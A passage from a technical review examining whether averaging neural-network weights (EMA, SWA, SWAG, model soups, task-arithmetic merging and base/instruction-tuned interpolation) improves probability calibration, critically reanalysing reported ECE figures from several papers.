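| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.58 → 1.99 | 1.99 → 1.04 | 3.20 → 1.70 | 2.46 → 1.20 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 12.62 → 8.88 | 3.35 → 3.57 | 13.09 → 7.14 | 5.97 → 4.07 |

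The paper's main text reports only the held-out figures and calls them test results. They exactly match the figures in appendix tables captioned "evaluation on hold-out 20% split". If the captions are right, the same images were used to choose the stopping epoch, fit the temperature and measure ECE. Choosing the epoch on those images favours the EMA, because the baseline runs to about the end of training.

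But that bias does not explain the gains. For the test runs, Morales-Brotons and colleagues kept the settings they had already chosen, and EMA still lowered ECE in four of the five cases. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gain was larger than on the held-out images.

The WideResNet is the exception. Averaging lowered its ECE on held-out images by only 0.18 percentage points, less than the spread between runs, although the paper claims a considerable reduction "across all models and datasets tried". On the test set its ECE was 4.88% without averaging and 5.03% with it, which is a tie. The other three EMA versions in the appendix, which differ in stopping rule, memory and batch-normalisation statistics, were clearly worse than the baseline, at 6.52%, 6.78% and 8.06%. Someone who looked only at the loss would have wrongly concluded that calibration had improved, because the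 main version's cross-entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as its accuracy rose by almost a percentage point.

Small differences in the table mean little because each of the 100 equal bins holds only 100 of the 10,000 images. A perfectly calibrated network with confidence 0.99 on half of the images and 0.6 on the rest would have an ECE of a little over 2% by chance alone. Some of the scaled CIFAR-100 figures are not far above that level, so they may reflect sampling noise as much as miscalibration. The drop from 20.57% to 8.12% for VGG-16 is far too large to be sampling noise. Its accuracy barely changed (70.57% against 70.46%), so the improvement must have come from changes in its confidence.

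### How much comes from stopping earlier

The EMA networks with the lowest loss come from well before the end of training. On CIFAR-100, they come from around epoch 120 for VGG-16 and epochs 70 to 92 for the WideResNet, while the baselines ran to epoch 200. The difference in epochs matters because calibration changes during training.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain why. They split a classifier's expected loss into two parts:

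loss = calibration error + refinement error

The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible remapping of the network's probabilities. It is low when the outputs separate the classes well, even if the probabilities are too high or too low. The calibration error is the part of the loss that this remapping removes. Berta and colleagues approximate the remapping with temperature scaling, so the loss after scaling estimates the refinement error and the drop in loss estimates the calibration error.

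When they tracked both parts of the loss for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two reached their minimums at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest total loss is a compromise. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error and correcting the confidence afterwards. Under that rule, a network's raw ECE at the stopping point hardly matters, because the later correction will change it.

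Morales-Brotons and colleagues also report EMA networks from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which always came later than the epoch with the lowest loss. The later network had the higher ECE in all five test comparisons. For VGG-16, ECE was 19.06% for SGD, 12.29% for EMA at its best accuracy and 5.66% for EMA at its lowest loss. For the WideResNet, the corresponding figures were 4.88%, 6.78% and 5.03%. In the four cases where EMA lowered ECE, the network with the best accuracy achieved between half and four fifths of the reduction, and the rest came from stopping even earlier.

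Stopping earlier can also lower accuracy. The VGG-16 had a test accuracy of 72.08% at its lowest loss, compared with 73.62% at its best accuracy and 72.82% for the baseline.

The remaining half to four fifths should not all be credited to averaging, because even the more accurate EMA networks stop long before epoch 200. Morales-Brotons and colleagues do not report the comparison needed here, an SGD network stopped at its own lowest loss. Such a network would be at some disadvantage, because in mid-training the learning rate is still high and the weights still fluctuate. A fairer control would be a shorter run whose learning rate reaches zero at about the epoch where the EMA stops.

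Averaging and early stopping are also hard to separate in this design because averaging helps only by making a network from the middle of the run good enough to use. Once the learning rate is close to zero, the EMA network is practically the same as the SGD network, so averaging improves nothing at the end of the run. Adding an EMA to an existing recipe and keeping the final weights may therefore not improve calibration.

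More averaging does not reliably improve calibration either. On the CIFAR-100 test set, a ResNet-18 EMA with a shorter memory and no recomputed statistics had an ECE of 6.86%, compared with 7.96% for the standard version. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ECEs were 4.94% and 7.14%. The standard version was more accurate on both datasets. For the WideResNet, the standard version was also better calibrated.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues suggest that an EMA estimates uncertainty better because it combines diverse solutions from different points in the run. The experiments cannot test this properly, because earlier checkpoints are both more diverse and less affected by the late phase of training, when confidence tends to grow.

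### What a single temperature could have supplied

Fitting a temperature to each network can reverse a ranking by ECE. This happened in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers that did not involve weight averaging. On one dataset, networks trained with an uncertainty-aware loss had an ECE of 5.1% to 6.0%, against 7.7% to 8.5% for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. With a temperature fitted to each network, the cross-entropy networks had the lower ECE, at 2.5% to 3.1% against 3.9% to 4.4%.

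In the EMA experiments, the averaged networks were still better calibrated than the baseline after temperature scaling in nine of the ten comparisons in the table. The exception is Tiny-ImageNet on the held-out images, where the scaled baseline reached 3.35% and the scaled EMA 3.57%, so EMA gave no benefit beyond that of temperature scaling alone.

But the baseline's temperatures look doubtful. For the WideResNet on the test set, scaling raised ECE from 4.88% to 8.24%. The fit minimises cross-entropy, not ECE, so ECE can rise a little, but it should not rise this much. Morales-Brotons and colleagues describe fitting the temperature on the 20% hold-out, but in the full-data runs the network had already trained on those images. The VGG-16 result is odd even in the held-out comparison, where ECE after scaling was 12.17%, far higher than in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment.

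A poor temperature for the baseline would exaggerate the advantage of averaging. For the WideResNet, a more cautious comparison is between the scaled EMA, at 2.91%, and the unscaled baseline, at 4.88%, which reduces EMA's advantage from five percentage points to two.

Older experiments with SWA provide an independent check. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR networks for 300 epochs and averaged one checkpoint per epoch after epoch 160. For ImageNet, they started from pretrained networks, trained them for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate and saved four checkpoints per epoch.

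Their main proposal was SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), which also uses the scatter of the checkpoints. It treats the weights as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the SWA weights:

w ~ N(w_SWA, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank))

Σ_diag holds the variance of each weight, and Σ_low-rank captures how weights vary together across the last few checkpoints. Maddox and colleagues drew 30 networks from this distribution and averaged their probabilities. SWAG is therefore an ensemble and takes as much compute to run as one. The ECE values, in per cent and calculated with 20 bins, were as follows.

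| Network and dataset | SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.83 | 4.08 | 3.66 | 1.58 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 2.55 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 0.53 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.66 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 18.70 | 15.14 | 2.91 | 3.95 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 10.12 | 7.00 | 1.75 | 5.87 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 4.79 | 6.84 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
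| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 5.45 | 5.09 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 4.78 | 6.05 | 1.83 | 2.79 |

SWA alone improved calibration in six of the eight cases and worsened it in two. One of the two was WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, where EMA also failed. For this combination, two groups using different averaging methods found that the baseline ECE was just under 5% and that averaging did not improve raw ECE. SWAG's low ECE here suggests that the SWA network was overconfident, since averaging probabilities tends to lower confidence.

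For the VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, SWA lowered the ECE by 3.6 points, and temperature scaling then lowered it by another 12.2. SWA with temperature scaling also had a lower ECE than SWAG in five of the eight cases, and it took a thirtieth of the computation to run. A single temperature could therefore correct most of the miscalibration in these networks.

The table has no column for SGD with a temperature, so it cannot show whether SWA still helps once both networks have been scaled. The losses suggest that it does for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy was 0.796 for SGD, 0.668 for SWA and 0.613 for SWA with a temperature. By the method of Berta and colleagues, calibration error accounted for only about 0.055 of the SWA network's loss. Scaling would have to reduce the SGD network's loss by more than three times as much to reach 0.613, which seems unlikely because its ECE was lower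 to begin with. SWA probably made this network better at separating the classes, which also fits the rise in accuracy from 80.76% to 82.40%, but left its confidence in greater need of correction.

Temperature scaling can fail when the test images differ from those used to fit the temperature, and SWA does little to help. Maddox and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs. The WideResNet's ECE was 15.6% with SGD, 14.1% with SWA, and 13.7% with SWA and temperature scaling. SWAG lowered it to 10.2%, which was still poor.

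### Averages that also change the training labels

In the experiments so far, the averaged weights did not affect training, but in semi-supervised learning they often do. Only a small part of the training set has labels, and the network trains on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. An overconfident network can therefore reinforce its own mistakes.

Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, used SWA or EMA weights to produce the pseudo-labels in PAWS, an existing semi-supervised method. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images, ECE fell from 23.2% to 19.3% with either average. With 10,000 labels, it fell from 19.8% to 16.4% with SWA and 16.8% with EMA. With 400 labels, it changed by about one point from 45.5%. On ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, ECE stayed at 18.6% with SWA and fell to 18.3% with EMA.

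Much of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the PAWS network with 4,000 labels had a mean confidence of 94.7% (71.5% accuracy plus 23.2% ECE). With SWA, mean confidence fell by about one point to 93.8%, while accuracy rose by three points. With EMA, lower confidence and higher accuracy each accounted for about half of the improvement.

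The networks were still badly overconfident afterwards, and temperature scaling might have helped far more. Loh and colleagues point out that fitting a temperature normally requires held-out labelled examples, which are scarce in this setting. Their results support averaging for training better networks from few labels. The results are weaker evidence about the average itself, because the averaged weights changed what the network learned.

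### Weight fusion in image segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as road, car or pedestrian. In *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation*, Sämann, Hammam and colleagues (2022) averaged such networks for street scenes. Their method, weight fusion, mixes two networks in unequal proportions. They varied the proportions in steps of 5% and kept the mixture with the best segmentation score on validation data.

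In a single-run experiment, a DeepLabV3+ network was trained for 50 epochs and then for ten more, with the learning rate falling and jumping back up in each of the ten. SWA averaged all 11 saved checkpoints equally, while weight fusion combined the epoch-50 checkpoint with whichever later one worked best. On test images from the driving dataset BDD100K, ECE was 24.6% for the epoch-50 checkpoint, 11.1% for SWA and 8.0% for weight fusion. On photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, both methods lowered ECE by about four to six percentage points, and neither was consistently better.

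These are large reductions, but the baseline had up to ten fewer epochs of training than the checkpoints in the averages. The ECE of the unaveraged later checkpoints would show how much of the gain came from the extra epochs. The baseline was also rather poorly calibrated for a DeepLabV3+ model, since four other runs on the same data had a mean ECE of 19.4%. Sämann and colleagues did not fit temperatures, so a general drop in confidence could explain the reductions.

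Their definition of ECE also differs from the usual one in that it gives every bin the same weight, however few pixels fall into it. The absolute values are hard to interpret anyway, because the paper gives a mean ECE of 6.5% in one table and 19.4% in another for what appear to be the same four networks, with identical segmentation scores.

Sämann and colleagues also fused pairs of networks from separate runs with different random seeds. The DeepLabV3+ runs started from an image-processing core pre-trained on ImageNet, and the Segmenter runs started from a core pre-trained on a different segmentation dataset, although they describe the runs as training from scratch. Each pair therefore shared much of its starting point, as the ingredients of a soup do. This makes the fusion less surprising, because independently trained networks usually cannot be averaged.

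The results depended heavily on the architecture. Fusion cut the mean ECE of DeepLabV3+ from 6.5% to 3.4% on BDD100K and from 11.2% to 4.1% on a second driving dataset, Cityscapes. For Segmenter and a third network, HRNet, it changed ECE by less than one percentage point. The best mixtures for DeepLabV3+ took only about 10% of their weights from one of the two networks, so they were closer to a small adjustment of the other network than to an equal average.

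### Language models

The clearest failure of SWA on clean labels appears in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to answer multiple-choice questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and averaged only these matrices. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

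| Question set | Accuracy, without → with SWA | ECE, without → with SWA | Cross-entropy, without → with SWA | ECE with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 77.9 → 81.2 | 9.1 → 14.9 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 4.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.2 → 77.0 | 6.4 → 14.2 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 11.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 78.3 → 82.7 | 8.3 → 14.2 | 0.68 → 1.06 | 6.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.8 → 63.5 | 30.3 → 27.9 | 1.14 → 1.87 | 10.9 |

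SWA made the model more accurate on all four question sets but worse calibrated on three. On the fourth, ARC-Challenge, the baseline's ECE has a standard error of 19.4 points, which makes it almost useless, but cross-entropy also got much worse there. Calibration worsened more on questions from datasets the models had not been trained on. For example, ECE rose from 11.4% to 35.3% on computer-science exam questions.

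Averaging probably did not cause all of this. If the models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence on OpenBookQA rose from about 87% to 96%. Such a large rise is hard to get by averaging logits, which is roughly what weight averaging does when the checkpoints are close together. The training schedule is a more likely cause. The SWA checkpoints came from a phase with a constant learning rate, half the maximum used in ordinary fine-tuning, and may already have been highly confident before averaging. Their individual ECEs would show which explanation is right, but Onal and colleagues compare SWA only with the ordinary fine-tuned model.

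SWAG sampled 15 models around the same SWA weights and averaged their probabilities, which reversed much of the harm to calibration. This again suggests overconfidence, which temperature scaling might have reduced with less computation. Later results for SWAG are less consistent. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), adding SWAG to LoRA lowered ECE from 3.0% to 2.0% in one comparison, though the spread between runs was larger than the difference, and raised it from 6.9% to 8.9% in another.

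Checkpoint averaging is now used in language model pre-training, but mostly for reasons other than calibration. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) compares averages of 2 to 20 neighbouring checkpoints with ensembles of the same checkpoints as ways to smooth out fluctuating task scores. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains on German tasks from merging checkpoints at the end of training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the released base model is an average of the last six checkpoints, with more weight on recent ones, and is stronger than any of them alone.

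These projects aimed to improve stability and task performance, and their gains don't show whether averaging affects calibration. The six A.X K2 checkpoints span only about eight billion tokens (pieces of text) of training and lie close together in weight space. For checkpoints this close, the logit approximation predicts little change in confidence, so the averaged model should be roughly as well or badly calibrated as the individual checkpoints.

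## Calibration experiments with separately fine-tuned models

A soup usually averages models that have finished training, so it avoids the early stopping that complicated the EMA results. These models can still differ in their training settings, many of which affect confidence.

### Twenty runs with different seeds

The most direct test of soup calibration gave a negative result. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, on ImageNet. The runs used the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the training images. Both the uniform soup and the ensemble were more accurate than single models, but only the ensemble had a lower ECE. Wortsman and colleagues plot these results but do not tabulate the values. They claim only that the soup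 did not improve calibration "substantially", which leaves room for a small gain.

If the models were overconfident throughout, an unchanged ECE means the soup's mean confidence rose by as much as its accuracy. The rise was probably small, since in a separate comparison, two runs with different seeds scored 79.3% and 79.2% on ImageNet, and their soup scored 79.8%.

Wortsman and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed because these can change calibration on their own. Label smoothing, for example, lowers confidence by moving a little of each training label's probability to the other classes. Suppose an engineer trains one model with label smoothing and another without, and their logits for a typical two-class picture are (1, 0) and (4, 0), which give confidences of 0.73 and 0.98. If the logits average linearly, the soup's logits are (2.5, 0) and its confidence is 0.92. If all three models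 are right on 92% of such pictures, the soup's confidence matches its accuracy, while the first model is underconfident by 19 percentage points and the second is overconfident by 6. Rescaling either model's logits with a single temperature could have corrected its calibration without averaging.

The fixed settings also limit the result, because runs that differ only in seed are more alike than the models in an ordinary soup. Averaging logits reduces confidence more when the models disagree more, so a more varied soup might behave differently. Architecture may matter too, as it did for the segmentation networks that Sämann and colleagues fused.

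Wortsman and colleagues also tried fitting a temperature to each model before averaging. This had no effect on the accuracy of the soup or the ensemble, as expected, because runs that differ only in seed should need nearly the same temperature T. Dividing every ingredient's final-layer weights by the same T also divides the soup's final layer by T, so all its logits are divided by T and the order of the classes stays the same.

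Fitting one temperature to the soup itself and another to a single model would be more informative. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends this for any comparison of log-likelihood.

### Why the ensemble was better calibrated

The ensembles of Wortsman and colleagues average logits, so their lower ECE cannot be due to averaging probabilities, which lowers confidence more. If the logits were linear in the weights, these ensembles would match the soup exactly. The gap in ECE must therefore come from the logits being nonlinear in the weights between the models.

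For two models mixed equally, Wortsman and colleagues derive the exact difference:

f_ens − f_soup = ∫ w(t)·f″(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here f″(t) is the second derivative of the logits along the straight line between the models. The weight w(t) is a triangle that peaks at the midpoint and has an area of 1/8. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 4 at both ends of the line and by 5 at the midpoint, and the lead follows a parabola in between. The lead's second derivative is −8 everywhere, so the ensemble's lead is smaller than the soup's by 1. With two classes, the ensemble's confidence would be 0.982 and the soup's 0.993.

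If this is typical, soups are more confident than ensembles of the same models, which would hurt the soups' calibration when the models are already overconfident. That is only a guess about the direction of the curvature.

### A soup for long-tailed data

Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *LT-Soups*, report better calibration for a soup. They work with long-tailed data, in which some classes have many examples and others very few. Their calibration test uses TinyImageNet-LT, which has 200 classes with between 500 and 5 training images each. The method has four steps:

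1. Take eight subsets of the training data. In the first, all classes are equally large. In the others, the largest class is 2, 4, 8 and so on times the size of the smallest, up to the full ratio of 100.
2. Fine-tune two CLIP models on different random resamples of each subset, and average each pair equally.
3. Start from the pre-trained weights and add the eight averages one at a time, from the most balanced subset to the least. Each new mixture is 30% the next average and 70% the mixture so far.
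4. Freeze the rest of the network and retrain only the final classifier on all the data.

The resulting average weights the models very unequally. The models trained on the least balanced subset contribute 30% of the weights, those trained on the most balanced subset contribute 2.5%, and the pre-trained model contributes 5.8%.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared LT-Soups with full fine-tuning of a single model and with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains only small added components such as LoRA matrices. They fitted a temperature for each method on validation data before measuring calibration. In the table, frequent classes have more than 100 training images.

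| Method | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, frequent classes | Cross-entropy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.2 | 0.36 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| PEFT | 77.1 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| LT-Soups | 78.6 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

ECE was 1.97% for full fine-tuning and 1.36% for LT-Soups. Each method had its own temperature, so a general drop in confidence does not explain the difference. But the difference is only 0.6 percentage points, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran each experiment with a single seed, so it could be due to chance. Brier score and cross-entropy improved more, but both also improve with accuracy, which was 5.4 points higher for LT-Soups.

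Aminbeidokhti and colleagues describe better calibration as an inherent advantage of merging models, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of merging. They give no calibration figures for an ordinary soup or for LT-Soups before classifier retraining. An ordinary soup of 16 models trained on the full dataset reached 77.6% accuracy, so averaging probably accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. The training data also matter, since a soup of 16 models trained on fully balanced subsets reached only 71.7%. That is lower than the accuracy of a single fully fine-tuned model, although the paper says that every soup did better than full fine-tuning.

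Retraining the classifier raised the accuracy of LT-Soups from 78.1% to 78.6% but didn't change the ordinary soup's accuracy. Retraining could still affect calibration more, because it can adjust each class's logits separately, whereas temperature scaling rescales them all by the same factor.

The PEFT results suggest another explanation. PEFT averages no models, yet it achieves 70% of LT-Soups' reduction in cross-entropy relative to full fine-tuning. Both methods stay close to the pre-trained weights. By the distance measure of Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, full fine-tuning moved the weights by 35.4, LT-Soups by 12.1 and PEFT by 10.3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing CLIP's weights less, and averaging is only one way to do that. Although the results are good evidence for LT-Soups as a complete method, they are weak evidence that averaging weights improves calibration.

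### Calibrate before or after merging?

If averaging does not correct confidence, one might try to calibrate the ingredients first. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, found that this can do a lot of damage. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and satellite images, and merged the results into one model for all eight. The simplest method they tested, task arithmetic, adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to the pre-trained weights:

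θ_merged = θ_pre + λ·(τ_1 + … + τ_8)

Here τ_t is the change for task t. A plain average corresponds to λ = 1/8.

Label smoothing of 0.1 barely changed the average accuracy of the separate ViT-B/32 models, which was 89.8% with smoothing and 89.9% without. But it reduced accuracy after merging from 70.4% to 51.0% with task arithmetic and from 83.3% to 60.7% with TSVM, a more elaborate method. The pre-trained model scored 47.3% without fine-tuning, so task arithmetic had lost most of its benefit.

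Yoshida and colleagues then varied the amount of smoothing. Models trained without smoothing were strongly overconfident, those trained with 0.01 were well calibrated, and those trained with 0.1 were underconfident. Accuracy after merging fell steadily as smoothing increased, so the well-calibrated models were less accurate after merging than the overconfident ones.

A likely reason is that changes learned for the other seven tasks disturb the logits, and a correct prediction survives only if the correct class's logit has a large enough lead over the others. Label smoothing limits this lead. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.1, the ideal output gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01, a lead of ln(91), or about 4.5. With smoothing of 0.01 the ideal lead is about 6.9, and without smoothing there is no limit. A disturbance that reduced the lead by 5 would therefore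 overturn the ideal prediction with smoothing of 0.1 but not with 0.01.

Yoshida and colleagues therefore advise merging overconfident models and then calibrating the merged model, for example with temperature scaling. For underconfident models, they propose first training a copy of each on unlabelled data to make the same predictions with more confidence. This raised TSVM's accuracy from 60.7% to 81.5%, but with another merging method, Iso-CTS, it lowered the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 models from 72.5% to 69.0%.

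These results are compatible with those for the 20 CLIP models, where calibrating the ingredients left accuracy unchanged. Temperature scaling after training only rescales the logits, so it preserves every prediction, whereas label smoothing changes what the network learns. The 20 models had also all learned the same task, so no changes made for other tasks could disturb their predictions.

Label smoothing is not necessarily harmful in an ordinary soup. In the main experiment of Wortsman and colleagues, a random hyperparameter search produced 72 CLIP models, each with a 50% chance of being trained with label smoothing of up to 0.25. The uniform soup of all 72 scored 79.97% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. Although this soup mixed smoothed and unsmoothed models, they were all trained for one task, and the drop was far smaller than the losses in the eight-task experiments.

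Reducing confidence before averaging can help when the ingredients differ greatly in confidence. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) studied mixtures of fine-tuned CLIP and zero-shot CLIP, the pre-trained model used as a classifier without further training. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the zero-shot model was well calibrated but the fine-tuned one was highly overconfident. The paper gives an example with three classes, dog, cow and camel, and a picture of a brown dog on grass. One model has logits (0.4, 0.6, 0), because grass suggests a cow, and the other has (0.4, 0, 0.6), because brown fur suggests a camel. Both models misclassify the image, but the average of their logits, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), gives the right answer. If the second model's logits were three times as large, the average would be (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), which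 predicts "camel".

Fine-tuning with label smoothing and mixup before averaging raised accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points on five variants of ImageNet. These techniques make confidence more even, but they can also change which features a model learns, so the change in confidence may not account for the whole gain.

*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) found that calibrating a standard model and a more robust one before averaging their outputs improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. Calibration changes how much each model contributes to the average because the two need different temperatures, which it would not do if they needed the same one. Even after both models are calibrated, their average may need its own temperature.

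### Shifted test images and low-rank adapters

Soups improve accuracy more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and unusual views of objects, the uniform soup of 72 models averaged 51.5%, compared with 47.8% for the best single model. Calibration on such images may not improve along with accuracy. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested three fine-tuning methods designed to keep CLIP robust. All three were more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted images, but their ECE there was higher.

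Oh and colleagues improved both accuracy and ECE with a method that trains the model to imitate a teacher, which is an EMA of the model itself. The method also changes the loss and constrains the final layer of the image network, so its gains cannot be credited to the EMA alone. The averaged weights guide training and are not the final model.

Mixing the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP might improve calibration, because it combines a well-calibrated model with a more accurate one. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports accuracy for a range of mixtures. With 30% fine-tuned weights, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 78.9% on ImageNet and from 58.1% to 63.3% on the shifted versions. These figures do not show whether confidence rose by more or less than accuracy. For language models, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measures both ECE and accuracy over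 a similar range of mixtures.

The evidence for ensembles is much stronger. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that ensembles were better calibrated than single models on shifted images, whether temperature scaling or other corrections were applied before or after averaging. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that averaging the outputs of five models, each with its own low-rank adapter, usually improved both accuracy and ECE considerably. Given the CLIP experiment, we can't assume either result holds for soups.

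ECE figures for soups of low-rank adapters are hard to find. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning in LT-Soups, accuracy was nearly the same as with a single LoRA model (77.1% and 77.2%). These figures do not show how averaging the adapters affected confidence.

*ReForge* (2026) reports ECE for merged models, but it improves calibration by running several of them. Its merging method gives a probability distribution over merged weights. It draws ten models from this distribution and averages their predicted probabilities. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and ECE than adding independent random noise to a single merged model, but it takes ten times as much compute to run as a single model.

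### Soups from a hyperparameter search

Most soups come from a hyperparameter search, which makes changes in calibration hard to interpret. The usual baseline is the model with the best validation accuracy, and its calibration depends partly on whether it was trained with label smoothing or mixup. The greedy soup procedure also selects ingredients by accuracy, so their average confidence depends partly on chance. If such a soup has a lower ECE than the best single model, it may only contain a better mix of high- and low-confidence models. A fairer test would compare the soup with all its ingredients, each scaled with its own temperature, rather than only with the most accurate one.

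Different learning rates complicate the comparison further. They change both how far each model moves from the pre-trained weights and how confident it becomes. At high rates, a loss barrier between the models can also make their average inaccurate.

Wortsman and colleagues describe a learned soup, which takes confidence into account. It chooses a weight for each ingredient and one temperature for the whole soup by minimising cross-entropy on validation data. A confident model therefore gets a large weight only if that improves the soup's probabilities after temperature scaling. On ImageNet, the learned soup was 80.9% accurate and the greedy soup 81.0%, while a learned soup with separate weights for each layer reached 81.4%. These accuracies do not show whether the learned soups were better calibrated. Training a learned soup requires holding all the ingredients in memory at once, which is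 impractical for very large networks.

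## Mixing pre-trained and instruction-tuned language models

The ingredients of a soup have usually gone through similar training. Many developers of language models publish both a pre-trained model and an instruction-tuned version, which are less similar. The tuned version is usually far more overconfident, and mixing its weights with those of the pre-trained model lowers its ECE considerably. The improvement could come from averaging itself, or the mixture could simply be regaining some of the pre-trained model's better calibration.

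### How instruction tuning affects confidence

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token of ordinary text, using a cross-entropy loss that favours accurate probabilities. Instruction tuning here means all later training on requests. It first trains the model on good answers, then usually rewards it for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. These rewards depend on the answer, not on whether the model's probabilities were accurate.

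*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed one open model, Olmo2-7B, through these stages. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its ECE was 16.3% after training on example answers, 19.6% after preference training and 21.2% after training on checkable answers. The pre-trained model was better calibrated than all three.

Other comparisons also found worse calibration after instruction tuning. Across six models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Putting the questions in a chat template, which marks the user's and model's turns, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that tuned open models were overconfident regardless of which instruction dataset their developers had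 used.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports much larger effects on MMLU-Pro, which has hard questions with up to ten answer options. For seven models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families, ECE was between 2% and 7% before tuning and between 33% and 66% afterward, while accuracy changed by at most three points. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

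### Accuracy and ECE along the line

The Cambridge researchers behind these figures then mixed the two sets of weights:

θ(λ) = (1−λ)·θ_pre + λ·θ_tuned

Linear interpolation gives the pre-trained model at λ = 0, the tuned model at λ = 1, and their plain average at λ = 0.5. The main results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line, but the choice hardly matters. For the equal mixture of Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, ECE was 26.5% with spherical interpolation and 26.6% with linear interpolation.

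They measured ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. They do not say how they computed confidence, but their evaluation software compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, so confidence is presumably the chosen option's share of the total. They report only accuracy for IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum length, and for a set of competition mathematics problems.

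The table gives results for linear mixing, in per cent.

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, BBH accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, BBH ECE | Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro accuracy | Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro ECE | Gemma-3-12B, IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 9.7 | 42.4 | 2.4 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 12.6 | 26.4 |
| 0.4 | 55.0 | 20.4 | 44.2 | 22.1 | 41.4 |
| 0.5 | 55.2 | 23.2 | 44.0 | 26.6 | 46.4 |
| 0.6 | 55.3 | 25.7 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 49.2 |
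| 0.8 | 55.1 | 30.9 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.9 | 55.1 | 33.0 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 75.1 |
| 1 | 53.7 | 38.4 | 39.8 | 53.3 | 77.1 |

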